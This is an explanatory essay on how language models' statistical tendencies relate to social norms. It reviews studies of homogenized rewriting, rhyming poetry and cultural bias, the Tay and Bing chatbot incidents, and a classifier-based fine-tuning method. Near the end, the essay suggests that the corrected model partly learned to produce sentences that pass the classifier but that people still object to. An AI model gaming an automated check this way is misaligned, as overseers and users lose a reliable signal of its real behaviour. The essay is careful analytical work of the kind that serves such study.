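# Evaluating and correcting normative content in language model outputs

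## Two meanings of "norm" and two complaints about model text

A large language model is a computer program that produces text by predicting, piece by piece, how a passage is likely to continue. Chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini run on such models. People make two complaints about the text that seem to conflict. Some find it too conventional, with a bland style and stereotyped content that are much the same whoever asks for it. Others object that it breaks rules a careful and decent writer would follow, because it can contain invented facts, abuse or instructions for doing harm. The companies that build the models respond by testing them and training them further, and some writers object to that too.

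Both groups judge the text against a norm, but "norm" can mean what is usual or what people ought to do. A model learns what is usual from its training text. Norms about what people ought to do come mostly later, when developers correct the model.

### How a model produces text

Models work on tokens, which are words, parts of words or single characters, including punctuation marks. In training, a developer runs a very large body of human writing through the model. At each point, the model assigns a probability to every possible next token, and the training procedure adjusts the model's internal numbers to raise the probability of the token that came next in the text. A model with only this training is called a base model.

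According to Shanahan (2022), in *Talking About Large Language Models*, someone who types "The first person to walk on the Moon was" is really asking which words are most likely to follow, given the statistics of the public stock of human text. "Neil Armstrong" is a good reply, just as "the Shire" is a good reply to "After the ring was destroyed, Frodo Baggins returned to". The computation is the same in both cases, even though the Moon landing happened and Frodo is fictional.

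The software generates text one token at a time. Given the prompt "The soup was", the model might assign 30 per cent to "hot", 20 per cent to "good", 5 per cent to "cold" and almost nothing to "Tuesday" (these figures are invented). The software draws one token at random, weighted by those probabilities, adds it to the text and runs the model again on the longer text. It stops when it draws a token that marks the end. A setting called temperature controls how random the draw is. At zero, the software always takes the most probable token, in this case "hot". Higher settings make the probabilities more equal, so the software draws less likely tokens more often.

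In *The Homogenization Problem in LLMs*, Rios-Sialer (2026) describes the result as a tree. Each beginning of a text is a fork, each complete text is a path from the root to a tip, and the probability of a text is the product of the probabilities along its path. Taking the most likely token at every fork follows a single path and ignores the rest of the tree. Some paths correspond to the helpful assistant that users meet, while other paths contain refusals, other personas and gibberish.

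### Fine-tuning and evaluation

Fine-tuning is further training of a base model on chosen examples or feedback, to change how it writes. Developers may supply example answers for it to imitate. They may also use reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people judge outputs and training pushes the model toward the kind they prefer. Shanahan illustrates the effect with an invented politician, Boris Frump, whom half the country adores and half detests. A base model that receives "Boris Frump is a" might be equally likely to continue with high praise or a crude anatomical insult. If the developer has told the raters to favour political neutrality, the fine-tuned model will produce something like "a well-known politician". The output is still a likely continuation, but now from among the words that raters would approve of.

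Evaluation is any procedure that scores a model's outputs or predictions against a standard, and a benchmark is a fixed evaluation that many developers share. Perplexity, one of the oldest measures, records how improbable human-written text is under the model, so nobody has to judge the text's quality. But before a test for truthfulness or abusive language can be scored, someone has to decide what counts as true or abusive.

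### What is probable and what is acceptable

The statistical norm is what is most usual or probable in a body of text, while the social norm is what a community considers acceptable, correct or required. The insult to Frump is a probable continuation, but most publishers would not print it. A continuation can also be improbable but acceptable. After "Twinkle, twinkle, little", nearly all the probability belongs on "star", but the Hatter in *Alice's Adventures in Wonderland* sings "bat" and no reader complains.

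Social norms also vary from place to place, which a single probability table does not make obvious. *Culture, Language, and Generative Language Models*, an opinion column in Communications of the ACM, points out that listeners in some cultures find a terse reply rude, while listeners in others find a long one overbearing. Almost everyone agrees that speakers should be honest, relevant and considerate, but people disagree once a developer has to turn those words into training examples. According to the column, most sets of such examples are machine translations, nearly always from North American English. So it is fair to ask anyone who objects that a model falls short of "the" social norm whose norm they mean.

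In *Exploring Value Biases*, Sivaprasad, Kaushik and colleagues (2024) tried to measure the two norms side by side. They asked GPT-4 for the average, the ideal and the first number that came to mind for each of forty everyday quantities. For daily hours of television, the mean replies were 3.36, 1.85 and 3.25 respectively. For 24 of the 36 quantities that gave usable answers, the spontaneous number was on the ideal side of the average, which the researchers interpreted as a pull from the usual toward the desirable. This result is weaker evidence than it looks, because most of the spontaneous numbers are between 2 and 6 whatever the subject (the figure for calories in a day is 3.7) and most of the ideals are below the averages, so a habit of producing small numbers would give much the same result.

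Their other experiment avoids the problem. They invented a hobby, "glubbing", gave GPT-4 a hundred people's weekly hours, and attached good grades to long hours in one version and to short hours in another. The average the model reported stayed close to the true one, but the number it gave spontaneously shifted toward whichever end of the range had the good grades.

The newest evidence comes from *Alignment Makes Language Models Normative, Not Descriptive* (Shapira, Tennenholtz and Reichart, 2026), which compares 120 pairs of models, each a base model and its fine-tuned counterpart from the same provider. It tests how well each model predicted 10,050 decisions that people had made in games of bargaining, persuasion, negotiation and repeated cooperation. The measure was the correlation between the probability a model gave to each choice and what the person did. Base models predicted these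 decisions better in 213 of 235 valid comparisons. Fine-tuned models predicted better in one-shot games, where players have no history of bluffing or retaliation, by 57 comparisons to 14, and in simple choices between lotteries, by 62 to 28.

Shapira and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning makes models better at predicting conduct that people endorse and worse at predicting conduct they merely exhibit. The second claim is well supported, at least for the open-weight models they could test. The first conflates two standards. Raters approve of fairness and cooperation, but the standard for the one-shot games was the Nash equilibrium, the set of choices from which no player gains by departing alone. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the equilibrium is for both players to betray each other. The fine-tuned models moved toward the Nash equilibrium, which is a kind of norm but not obviously a norm of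 decency.

### The argument of Hristova, Magee and Soldatic

The best-developed account of how the two complaints are related comes from media and social theory. In *The problem of alignment*, Hristova, Magee and Soldatic (2024) observe that people see the output of these systems as "dangerously normative and not normative enough". They describe alignment, which means fitting a model's behaviour to human values or wishes, as laying a normative structure over a statistical one.

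They argue, roughly, that a base model learns language from the statistics of its training text, and that the same statistics also produce racist, sexist or embarrassingly intimate remarks. Their example is the chatbot that Microsoft added to its Bing search engine in 2023. The public and the developers treat such remarks as anomalies, although the statistical process is working as it always does. Developers therefore use RLHF to pull the model back toward a distribution that human judges find desirable. The statistical norm, which one might have expected to be the standard, thus comes under "constant control, correction and evaluation". The correction also adds a norm of its own by pooling the judgments of many contract workers and users, which Hristova and colleagues see as a second, human averaging on top of the machine's statistics. Drawing on queer theory, Rios-Sialer similarly argues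 that training amplifies whatever dominates the data, and that fine-tuning then homogenizes the output again, toward what laboratories deem safe.

Hristova and colleagues draw on the French sociologist Émile Durkheim's idea that a transgression reaffirms a society's rules, because the reaction to it makes the rules visible. They use this idea as a method. If nobody outside a company can inspect the rules that govern its chatbot, an outsider can still infer them from what gets treated as an error, so the researchers had ChatGPT repeatedly edit a passage of James Joyce's *Ulysses*. The method is sensible, but its sociological basis is weaker, since Durkheim's idea concerns a society whose own members react to the offence. When a developer retrains a model, the firm and its raters are the ones reacting, and the public may never learn that there was an offence.

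The other borrowing is from the artist and writer Hito Steyerl. In *Mean Images*, Steyerl (2023) wrote that the products of picture generators "represent the norm by signalling the mean". She typed her own name into Stable Diffusion and got back an unflattering, oddly aged portrait, which she took to be society's view of her as filtered through average internet garbage. She likens such pictures to the composites of Francis Galton, the Victorian eugenicist who overlaid photographs of faces to produce "types" such as the criminal. Her point is partly a pun, since "mean" can also be shabby, stingy or nasty, but her serious charge is that a statistic about what is common starts to pass for a standard of what is proper, without anyone having asked "whose mean?"

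### A sample is not an average

Taken literally, the charge about averages is wrong for text. No token lies halfway between "hot" and "good", and software that draws from a distribution will produce one or the other. The base model in Shanahan's example produces either praise or abuse of Boris Frump, never a compromise. Shanahan also warns against expecting the model to reply like an average person, because it represents what an enormous population wrote collectively, experts included. Steyerl herself notes that the pictures converge on extremes, such as anorexic bodies, which hardly anyone has and which then serve as a norm that is closer to an ideal than to a mean.

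Hristova and colleagues concede that results are distributions and not "a singular mean value", and in their conclusion they redirect Steyerl's criticism, locating the averaging less in the models than in the measures that correct them. This conclusion seems to deserve more weight than their opening formula. "A well-known politician" is the sort of bland phrase that critics of conformity dislike, and in Shanahan's example it appears only after fine-tuning, as a remedy for text that was not normative enough. If that is typical, making text more normative produces some of the blandness those critics complain about.

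Recent work also weakens the reply that models merely sample. *Talking About Large Language Models* treated fine-tuning as a slight skew of the distribution. *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (2026) reports a larger effect, in which instruction-tuned models collapse to a single output even when the temperature or the prompt is changed. The same models can describe the right distribution accurately, and the comparison with base models indicates that fine-tuning makes the failure worse. Suppose 60 per cent of a population would answer yes to a question. A faithful sampler would produce "yes" about six times in ten, but a collapsed model produces it every time. Its output is still the most common answer and not the mean, but it leaves out the other 40 per cent, which is most of what Steyerl was worried about.

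Speaking of an average is also defensible when it describes many outputs together. Rios-Sialer had Claude 3.5 Haiku write love stories about a nurse, scored them on features such as the characters' gender, and averaged the scores. The average story was about a woman in a heterosexual relationship, unless the opening words made the nurse a man. This average is informative about the model even if no single story matches it, though it depends on which features the investigator chose to score.

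A preprint by Hristova, Magee and Soldatic (2023), also titled *The Problem of Alignment*, separates three demands on a model: well-formed sentences, agreement with the world, and moral goodness. It explains perplexity, the measure for the first demand, as a matter of not surprising people, but perplexity measures how poorly the model predicts what people write. The published article drops the three-part scheme from its introduction, which is a pity because the scheme makes the famous phrase much less paradoxical. A text can be trite in its wording and false in its claims, so a critic who calls it too normative and another who calls it not normative enough may both be right, because they are referring to different norms.

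The phrase also doesn't specify who is complaining. Critics of conformity, including Steyerl and Rios-Sialer, object to the dominance of the statistical norm and to its exclusion of some groups and styles. Developers start from the social norm, treating abuse and fabrication as defects that fine-tuning can reduce. Critics of the word "hallucination", the usual name for a model's plausible falsehoods, deny that the model has departed from any norm in producing them. The column in Communications of the ACM argues that all of a model's output is hallucinated in the same sense, because none of it is based on anything outside language, and that only a larger system with a purpose and a source to check against can be truthful. Theorists of control focus on the process of correction rather than on individual outputs. Among them, Hristova and colleagues compare alignment to early medicine's efforts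 to normalise deviant patients, a history they take from Georges Canguilhem and Michel Foucault, though they say they do not consider alignment work misguided.

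## The case that model text is too conventional

Conformity is the easier of the two complaints to measure. A researcher can ask a model to revise a piece of writing and count what changed, or request thousands of poems and compare them with poems that people wrote. Most of the results are unfavorable to the models, though they don't all show the same fault.

In its strong form, the complaint is that models pull writing toward one register, a few familiar forms and a narrow range of opinion, even when the user asks for something else. Dullness alone is not the objection, since plenty of human prose is dull and a dull text may suit its purpose. Critics add that a model asked to help with a text treats whatever is unusual in it as a fault to repair. A writer can ignore conventional text that a model generates, but if the model removes what the writer did on purpose, what is statistically common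 has begun to work as a social rule for how people should write.

### Editing Joyce

Hristova and colleagues used *Ulysses* to try to catch a model making such repairs. They first considered Joyce's later and stranger novel, *Finnegans Wake*, but ChatGPT recognised it immediately and treated it as a classic. The prose of *Ulysses* is less unusual, so they expected ChatGPT to edit its opening more as it would edit anyone's writing.

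The researchers asked ChatGPT to "redact the following text" according to whatever output rules it had originally received, and then to list its changes. They repeated both requests on each new version until ChatGPT found nothing more to change or produced nearly the same text twice in a row.

ChatGPT mainly changed names and concrete details. "Buck Mulligan" became "Person A", then "Entity A", "Entity", "Being" and finally a placeholder in square brackets. A Latin phrase from the Mass also became a placeholder. Joyce has Mulligan hold a bowl aloft and intone, but in successive versions he held an object aloft, then lifted an object and uttered, and finally "elevated an element and created a sound".

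The researchers then gave ChatGPT this skeleton and asked it to make the text more creative, so that it would read like literary fiction. It produced a pirate story about a Captain Thorn, a fantasy with a staff of gnarled oak, and a ghost story set at a lighthouse. (The article also prints a "sorcery" version, but it is word for word the same as the fantasy, presumably by mistake.)

Hristova and colleagues compare the first phase to a speech disorder described by the linguist Roman Jakobson, in which patients lose specific words and fall back on general ones such as "thing". ChatGPT kept the grammar of who does what to whom but dropped what made the passage distinctive. They tentatively attribute the stock genres to how common such stories are on the internet. They conclude that the process is more than censorship, because it preserves the structure of a message while discarding anything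 that doesn't help communicate it.

The problem is the word "redact", which can mean "edit" but in current English usually means blacking out confidential details. ChatGPT described the names as "sensitive information" in its own list of changes, so it most likely took the word in the second sense. The researchers deliberately left the word undefined to imitate casual use, but this makes it impossible to tell whether the result reflects a preference for generality or an ambiguous verb. Repeating the request adds to the problem, because asking the model to redact a text that has already lost its names more or less forces further abstraction. By the second phase, too little of Joyce's text was left for anyone to recover its Dublin setting.

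The experiment used only one passage and had no plainer prose for comparison, so it illustrates the complaint better than it supports it. The second phase is perhaps more useful, because ChatGPT turned to pirates and ghosts when it was free to be creative.

### Three hundred stories, rewritten

*Voice Under Revision* (van Nuenen, 2026) tests the same idea on a much larger scale. It uses 300 true first-person stories, averaging 244 words, from sources including oral histories, Reddit posts and written recollections. Three recent models, GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, rewrote every story once with each of three prompts. One prompt asked the model to improve the story while preserving its meaning, another simply to rewrite it, and the third to improve it while preserving the author's voice and emotional tone. This produced 2,700 rewrites to compare with the originals.

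Van Nuenen measured thirteen markers of style. Two concern very common words, mostly function words such as "the" and "of". Scholars use these words to identify authors because each writer uses them fairly consistently. Five concern vocabulary, including average word length and how often words recur. The other six are sentence length, commas, dashes, contractions, first-person pronouns and words for emotions.

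Commas and contractions have no common unit, so the study uses Cohen's d, which expresses a difference between two averages in terms of how much the texts vary anyway:

d = (average of the rewrites − average of the originals) ÷ standard deviation

The standard deviation is roughly how far a text typically falls from the average. As an invented example, suppose the originals average 8 commas with a standard deviation of 4, and the rewrites average 12. Then d is 1, and if comma counts follow a bell curve, the average rewrite has more commas than about 84 per cent of the originals. By convention, a d of 0.2 is a small effect, 0.5 is medium and 0.8 is large. The figures below are averages of the size of the change across all thirteen markers, regardless of whether each marker rose or fell.

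| Model | "Improve" | "Rewrite" | "Improve", preserving voice |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 0.60 | 0.78 | 0.37 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 1.29 | 1.15 | 0.93 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1.45 | 1.57 | 0.97 |
| Mean | 1.11 | 1.16 | 0.76 |

Leaving out the word "improve" made almost no difference, so the models were not responding to a hint that the story was poor. Asking them to preserve the voice cut the mean effect by 32 per cent, but the remaining effect was still close to "large". Under the "improve" prompt, each of the thirteen markers moved in the same direction in all three models, which come from competing companies. Contractions fell by 31 per cent; in one story, "I can't stop crying" became "I cannot stop crying". First-person pronouns fell by 9 per cent, commas rose by two-thirds, and the share of texts with at least one dash rose from 26 to 72 per cent.

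Some of the changes go beyond polish. Connectives such as "because" became rarer, while abstract nouns such as "realization" and phrases such as "looking back" became more common. As a result, the narrator of a rewritten story tends to look back on events already understanding them, while the original narrator was often still in the middle of them. Asking the model to preserve the writer's voice could even make the problem worse. One person had written plainly about messaging a stranger online because the name the stranger had adopted was worrying. When asked to preserve the voice, Claude added "Something inside me shifted" and "Maybe especially strangers".

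To test whether a writer's habits survived rewriting, van Nuenen used spelling patterns and word length to try to match each rewrite to its source among the 300 originals. Random guessing would be right 0.3 per cent of the time. The method found the right source for 14.3 per cent of GPT-5.4's rewrites, but only 1.7 per cent of Claude's and 1.0 per cent of Gemini's.

The evidence from contractions is weaker because Van Nuenen's description conflicts with the printed effect size. Van Nuenen writes that contractions fell in transcribed speech but rose slightly in recollections that were already formal, as if the models were drawing both toward a common register. This pattern would be good evidence for a statistical norm, because a bias toward formality alone should lower contractions everywhere. But the effect size printed for the recollections is −0.11, which is a small fall.

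The larger gap is that the study didn't compare the models with a human editor. Anyone asked to improve a breathless, misspelled story would probably correct the spelling and break up the run-on sentences, so the study can't show whether the models went further than a person would. It also can't separate the effects of pretraining from those of fine-tuning, and van Nuenen concedes that nobody has checked which of these changes readers notice.

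### A human baseline

*How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* (Abdulhai, White and colleagues, 2026) compares human and model revisions of 86 essays about self-driving cars. University students wrote the essays in 2021, before ChatGPT existed, and revised them after an expert commented on each one. The researchers gave the same drafts and comments to GPT-5-mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Haiku.

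The researchers compared the revisions using embeddings, which turn each text into a point in a space where texts of similar content lie close together. The students' revisions moved their essays short distances in many directions, while the models' revisions moved them further, in much the same direction, into a region where no student's essay lay. This shift did not depend on asking for a thorough revision. When the prompt allowed only minimal edits, the models still removed between 31 and 56 per cent of the pronouns and increased adjectives by 40 to 87 per cent.

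These students are not an ideal comparison for an editing tool either. They were revising their own work, and people are attached to their own sentences and may not want to rewrite them much. A professional editor would be a fairer comparison, but an editor told to fix only the grammar would hardly remove a third of the pronouns.

In one example, the model changed a student's argument, which is worse than a loss of style. The student had concluded that America was perhaps not ready for self-driving cars, since their advantages did not outweigh their drawbacks. Claude Haiku was supposed to correct only the grammar, but it wrote that the drawbacks did not outweigh the benefits and kept the conclusion that America was not ready. This mistake reversed the premise, removed the "perhaps", and left a conclusion that no longer follows. Abdulhai and colleagues count it as part of a general drift toward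 support for self-driving cars.

The two studies disagree about whether models change the meaning of a text. Van Nuenen found that originals and rewrites had an average similarity of 0.84 to 0.90, depending on the model, compared with 0.22 for random pairs of texts, and inferred that the models had changed the form but not the content. Abdulhai and colleagues inferred from their measurements that models do change meaning. Both studies used the same small embedding model, although Abdulhai and colleagues repeated the analysis with others. Differences in the texts and prompts may explain some of the disagreement, but a similarity score probably can't settle it. Swapping "drawbacks" and "benefits" leaves nearly every word of an essay in place, so the score would probably hardly change, even if the argument did.

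### Poems that rhyme

Models also tend toward conventional forms when they write from scratch rather than revise someone's text. Rhyme is a convenient test of this because poets have largely given it up. For the 2025 study *Cultural Collapse*, Heuser collected 15,018 poems from models including ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini, DeepSeek and Llama. Some prompts asked for rhyme, some asked for unrhymed verse, and the rest did not mention rhyme.

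A program compared the sounds at the ends of lines within each stanza and counted only exact matches. It classed a poem as rhymed if at least four lines in ten rhymed. Heuser checked this rule against poems that scholars had labelled by hand. Of the poems the program classed as rhymed, 88 per cent were, and it found 90 per cent of all the rhymed poems.

He then applied the same program to about 1,000 published poems for each half-century, by poets born between 1600 and 2000. For three centuries, between 84 and 91 per cent of the poems rhymed. The share fell to 70 per cent in the late nineteenth century, 14 per cent in the early twentieth and 4 per cent among postwar poets. With no instruction about rhyme, the models rhymed 95 per cent of the time, and no model fell below 93 per cent.

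Heuser concludes that models are more conservative in form than any period in history. The evidence is overwhelming for the present but weaker for earlier centuries. The detector misses one rhymed poem in ten, so the gap between 91 and 95 per cent is small, and a rule that accepts only exact matches will miss the half-rhymes that some older poets used freely. Two of the prompts that were meant to leave the form open also asked for four-line stanzas or for lines in groups of two, and both layouts suggest rhyme.

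When told not to rhyme, the models still rhymed in 53 per cent of their poems. Gemini Pro did so in 88 per cent of cases and OLMo2, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, in 83 per cent. The Claude models rhymed in 50 per cent, ChatGPT in 36, DeepSeek in 31 and Llama in 25. Some of this rhyming reflects a gap in knowledge rather than a bias towards rhyme, because the prompts included requests for blank verse, which is metrical but unrhymed, and every model except ChatGPT tended to answer those with rhyme. The models are also old, with ChatGPT 3.5 and 4 several generations behind current ones, so the percentages may not reflect what a user would get today.

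Heuser also tested models without mentioning rhyme, by asking them to continue 5,823 historical poems from the first five lines and discarding any continuation that seemed memorised. The models rhymed less when the opening was modern, but every model still rhymed more than postwar poets do, with effect sizes from d = 0.45 for ChatGPT to d = 1.46 for Claude.

Heuser tested whether models rhyme so much because their training text is full of rhyme. He looked for known poems in the training data of OLMo2 and checked which poems the closed models could recite. The poems he found were no more likely to rhyme than those he did not find, so he looks for the cause in how models process verse and names fine-tuning as one contributor. But his test covers poems from scholarly collections and two poetry organisations, and the internet also holds many song lyrics, nursery rhymes and birthday verses. If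 models learned what a poem is from those, their rhyming does follow a statistical norm, though not the norm of people who publish poetry.

### Smoothing over conflict

The complaint about opinion is harder to assess, because a bland answer may or may not hide a disagreement. Hejazi, Franch and colleagues argue in *From conflict to concealment* (2025) that models present a "digital utopia", a world without friction between groups. When they asked ChatGPT for ten profiles of truck drivers and ten of nurses, it alternated between men and women in both lists, starting with a man for the truck drivers and a woman for the nurses. Yet when they asked for the actual proportions, ChatGPT put women at about 6 per cent of truck drivers and 88 per cent of nurses.

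When asked to take the real distribution into account, the model produced eight male and two female truck drivers. Hejazi and colleagues consider this very consistent with what one might expect. This is closer to the real distribution, but if 6 per cent of drivers are women, a random group of ten would include two or more women only about 12 per cent of the time.

Heuser found something similar on a larger scale when he asked models to play an editor at Random House recalling which authors the firm published in a given year between 1950 and 2000, and each author's race. About half of the nearly 44,000 authors the models listed were white, compared with a historical share of 90 to 95 per cent. In most models' lists of fiction authors from 1800 to 2000, 90 to 100 per cent were women, compared with an actual share of 40 to 50 per cent.

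"Too conventional" has a different meaning here. A group of truck drivers that is half female departs from the statistical norm but conforms to the social norm that any job is open to anyone. Steyerl objected that image generators repeat what is dominant in society, whereas Hejazi and colleagues object that text generators conceal it. A default that meets one objection will be open to the other. The historical case is easier to judge, because a publisher's list is a matter of record, and a reader who believed the invented list would not know that the firm had published very few Black authors.

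The profiles are illustrations, not a systematic measurement, and another example from the same researchers shows how awkward the remedy can be. They had a model take a restaurant order from a customer who gave his religion as Muslim and asked for a pork chop. The model wrote down the order without comment, which the researchers understandably regarded as ignoring a conflict. After further training, a model told a Hindu customer that his diet did not allow pork. But a Muslim who orders pork has presumably made up his own mind, and a waiter who corrected him would be applying a stereotype.

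### People who write with models

All of this concerns text that models produced with little human involvement. Abdulhai and colleagues also had 100 native English speakers in the United States write an essay on whether money leads to happiness. They randomly assigned 45 people to write alone and let the other 55 use GPT-4o mini however they liked. Of those 55, 27 relied on it heavily and 28 had it write little or none of their text, including 12 who refused to let it write anything.

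Another model, GPT-4o, then classified each essay as for, against or neutral. The share of neutral essays was 68.9 per cent higher, in relative terms, among heavy users than among people who wrote alone. The heavy users' essays also contained half as many pronouns and clustered tightly, while the light users' essays were spread out much like those of the control group.

The design doesn't quite establish the obvious interpretation, that using the model led people to abandon their opinions. Access to the model was randomly assigned, but participants chose how much to use it. Those with no strong view about money and happiness might have been more likely to let the model write the essay, and perhaps would have written a neutral one anyway. The tight clustering is harder to explain this way, since indifferent people writing alone would presumably still use their own words.

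The direction of the shift also varies with the subject. Essays about money became more neutral, whereas the students' essays about self-driving cars became more favourable to the technology. So models don't always push text toward the middle. They seem to have a usual answer to each question, and for some questions that answer favours one side.

For writers outside the West, a model's usual answer may reflect another culture. In *AI Suggestions Homogenize Writing Toward Western Styles and Diminish Cultural Nuances*, Agarwal, Naaman and Vashistha (2024) recruited 60 people in India and 58 in the United States, all of whom had lived in their own country since birth. Each wrote four short pieces in English, one each about a favourite food, public figure and festival, and one asking their boss for two weeks' leave. About half saw suggestions of up to ten words from GPT-4o as they typed, which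 they could accept with one key.

Agarwal and colleagues found that a model's writing suggestions led Indian participants to write more like Americans, both in what they mentioned and in how they described it. Some wrote about their own food and festivals as if explaining them to a Western visitor. The most frequent suggestions for food included "is pizza because" and "is sushi because", and for festivals "is christmas because". Indians accepted 25 per cent of suggestions in an average task and Americans 19 per cent. Suggested text made up 53 per cent of the Indian essays and 42 per cent of the American ones.

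Both groups wrote faster. Indians cut their time by 35 per cent and Americans by 30 per cent, but the difference was not statistically significant. Indians gained less speed per accepted suggestion, and the researchers suspect this is because they had to correct more of what they accepted. They report that Indians altered suggestions in 63.5 per cent of tasks, against 59.4 per cent for Americans. This part of the case is weak, because the researchers got a significant result by resampling the data 100 times for each group and treating the resamples as independent observations, which makes almost any gap look significant. The resamples vary by more than four percentage points within each group, which is as large as the difference between the groups.

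The effect also seems to reach experts who write for a living, judging by peer reviews for the 2026 International Conference on Learning Representations, a large machine-learning conference. Abdulhai and colleagues selected papers that had received one review written entirely by a person and one written entirely by a model, according to detection software. The model-written reviews gave scores one point higher on average. They also focused less on a paper's clarity and importance and more on whether others could reproduce it or apply it at scale. Reviewers who delegate the job may be less demanding to begin with, so the model did not necessarily cause the higher scores.

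### Replies to the complaint

One reply is that conventional writing is only a default, which users can change. There is some evidence for this, though it is mixed. Llama obeyed three-quarters of the instructions to avoid rhyme, and a more precise request brought the truck drivers closer to reality. When Agarwal and colleagues tested their system before their study, GPT-4o gave Indian suggestions once the text contained something Indian. But the user has to supply that first Indian detail, and someone using autocomplete has no prompt to adjust.

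Instructions also affect some features more than others. In van Nuenen's data, asking the model to preserve the voice roughly halved the changes to emotion words and word length, but reduced the changes to first-person pronouns and function words by only 10 to 15 per cent. He suggests that users have more control over what a model adds than over what it removes. Most of the figures fit this, but contractions are an exception, because the same request restored them to about their original level.

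Another reply is that the result depends on the measure. By the usual tests of vocabulary, which measure variety within a text, the rewritten stories were more varied than the originals, with one index of diversity up by 53 per cent. An evaluation that rewarded unusual words would therefore have scored the models as increasing variety. But the rewrites were more alike as a group, and an older model, GPT-2, could predict their wording more easily.

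The same doubt applies to measures that favour the critics. Counting commas or letter patterns can't distinguish a writer's voice from a mistake. The person who couldn't stop crying, for example, had also written "reoccurring" for "recurring". Correcting the word brings the story a little closer to standard prose, so a measure of stylistic distance counts the change as a loss of individuality, even though the writer might have been glad of it.

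People may also want convention. A request for two weeks' leave doesn't need to be original, and "finds you well" was among the most common suggestions for that task. When Abdulhai and colleagues surveyed their participants, heavy users rated their essays as less creative and much less in their own voice than people who had written alone did, yet they were about as satisfied with the result. They did not report struggling less with the writing, so saved effort doesn't obviously explain their satisfaction. Their satisfaction is good evidence against the claim that models fail the people who use them. It does less to address concerns about writing as a whole, since each of the 27 heavy users saw only one essay and couldn't know how much it resembled the others.

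## The case that model text is not normative enough

Developers mostly worry about the opposite fault. A base model imitates what people have written, and people have written a great many insults, slurs and pieces of terrible advice. Nothing in its training marks them as things to avoid. If a company released a base model as it was, users would sooner or later get abuse from it, so the company has to add a social standard that the statistics do not supply. (Falsehoods belong on the list too, if truthfulness is a norm of writing, though critics of the word "hallucination" dispute that.)

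The argument holds even if most people aren't nasty. Peng, Li and colleagues (2020), in *Reducing Non-Normative Text Generation from Language Models*, point out that internet text mixes groups with different norms and includes trolls who break norms on purpose, while stories need villains. A model that imitated human writing perfectly would therefore still sometimes produce the wrong text for the occasion, such as a threat suited to a thriller in a reply to a customer. Leaving the model alone isn't neutral, because its output then follows whatever standard prevailed in the training texts most similar to the prompt.

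### From Tay to Bing

An early example is Tay, an experimental chatbot that Microsoft released on Twitter in March 2016. Motherboard reported that Tay began as a nerdy attempt to reach teenagers but was expressing racism, Holocaust denial and admiration for Hitler in less than 24 hours. Two days after the launch, Microsoft's head of research, Peter Lee, apologised for Tay's "unintended offensive and hurtful tweets" (Vanian, 2016, *Microsoft Says It's Deeply Sorry For Its Offensive Chat Bot*).

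Lee also said that XiaoIce, a similar Microsoft chatbot in China, had never attracted such abuse. Tay is a weaker example than its fame suggests, because it is much older than today's models and its behaviour seems to have depended heavily on its users. But a developer who wanted to prevent a repeat would still have had to decide what the chatbot must not say.

The chatbot that Microsoft added to Bing in February 2023 became notorious for its intimate remarks, but it looked successful by the usual measure. Knight reports in *Microsoft on what it learned in the first seven days* that 71 per cent of users gave its answers a thumbs-up in the first week, and that the complaints Microsoft acknowledged included trouble with live sports scores. Yet around 17 February, Microsoft limited users to 50 messages a day and five per conversation, as the software developer Simon Willison noted at the time.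 It also added filters that cut the chatbot off when users encouraged it to talk about its opinions or feelings.

Conversations that Microsoft wanted to prevent evidently occurred despite a high average rating. The new limits mostly stopped users from having long, personal conversations, rather than teaching the model to behave differently in them. Microsoft soon began to relax the limits.

### A comic strip as a standard

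Peng and colleagues tried to change the model itself, working with the smallest version of GPT-2, which OpenAI released in 2019. They called conduct "normative" if it fits a group's shared standards, and added that non-normative conduct need not be immoral or worthless. Toxic language is only one kind of non-normative content, since a polite sentence can describe a theft.

The first step was to find a way to judge the text. Frazier and colleagues had already built a classifier by training BERT, a language model often used for sorting text, on *Goofus & Gallant*, a comic strip for American children. Goofus always misbehaves and Gallant always behaves well, so the strip provides labeled examples of both kinds of behavior.

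Peng and colleagues adapted this classifier to 900 sentences from *Plotto*, a catalogue of plots, and to summaries of 2,276 science-fiction stories. Their third collection, ROCstories, contains 52,666 very short stories about everyday life. The comic-trained classifier worked poorly on those, so they collected new labels and trained a separate classifier.

They then fine-tuned a copy of GPT-2 on each collection, to make it write in that style, and corrected each copy in a loop. The model received a sentence from the collection and wrote the next one. The classifier gave the new sentence a score, C, of 1 if it was normative or neutral and 0 if it was non-normative. That score entered the loss, the quantity that training tries to reduce:

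loss = L × (1 + ρβ(1 − C))

Here L is the average word loss, which measures how improbable the correct words were under the model. The researchers set the strength of the penalty with ρ, while β starts at 1 and falls by 0.05 each round. Suppose L is 3 and ρ is 1. A normative sentence has a loss of 3, and a non-normative one has a loss of 6 at the start and 4.5 ten rounds later. The researchers keep L in the formula to stop the model from drifting into incoherent fragments. The paper does not make clear what the "correct" words are in a sentence that the model made up, so readers have to judge which way the penalty pushes from the results rather than from the formula alone.

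As a human check, seventy crowd workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk labelled the sentences. At least three workers labelled each sentence, and the majority label was final. The table gives the percentage of continuations that the classifier and the workers labelled non-normative, before and after the correction.

| Collection | Classifier, before | Classifier, after | People, before | People, after |
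|---|---|---|---|---|
| ROCstories | 64.2 | 26.4 | 58.5 | 22.6 |
| *Plotto* | 81.3 | 59.2 | 72.9 | 53.1 |
| Science fiction | 35.1 | 15.8 | 26.6 | 18.3 |

The correction worked without making the model noticeably less fluent, as perplexity hardly changed. The sizes of the drops are rough because the tests for ROCstories and *Plotto* used only about 50 sentences per model. For science fiction, the classifier's figure fell by more than half, but the workers' fell by less than a third. The classifier was stricter than the workers before the correction and slightly more lenient afterwards. One would expect this if the model had partly learned to write sentences that pass the classifier but that people still object to.

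The starting figures come from models that had just been trained on fiction, so the 81 per cent reflects how much wrongdoing goes into plots, not how GPT-2 would treat an ordinary user. One sentence counted as non-normative described a man who felt superior to his family because he was rich. A normative one read "He then makes a generous and appropriate sacrifice." A novelist could do more with the rich man, and a model that avoided him could be criticised for writing too conventionally.

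The standard was narrow. For two of the collections, it came from a comic strip about good manners, and Peng and colleagues acknowledge that it represents mainstream American ideals. The classifier also processed each sentence without its context, so it could miss a sentence that was harmless on its own but sinister in the story.

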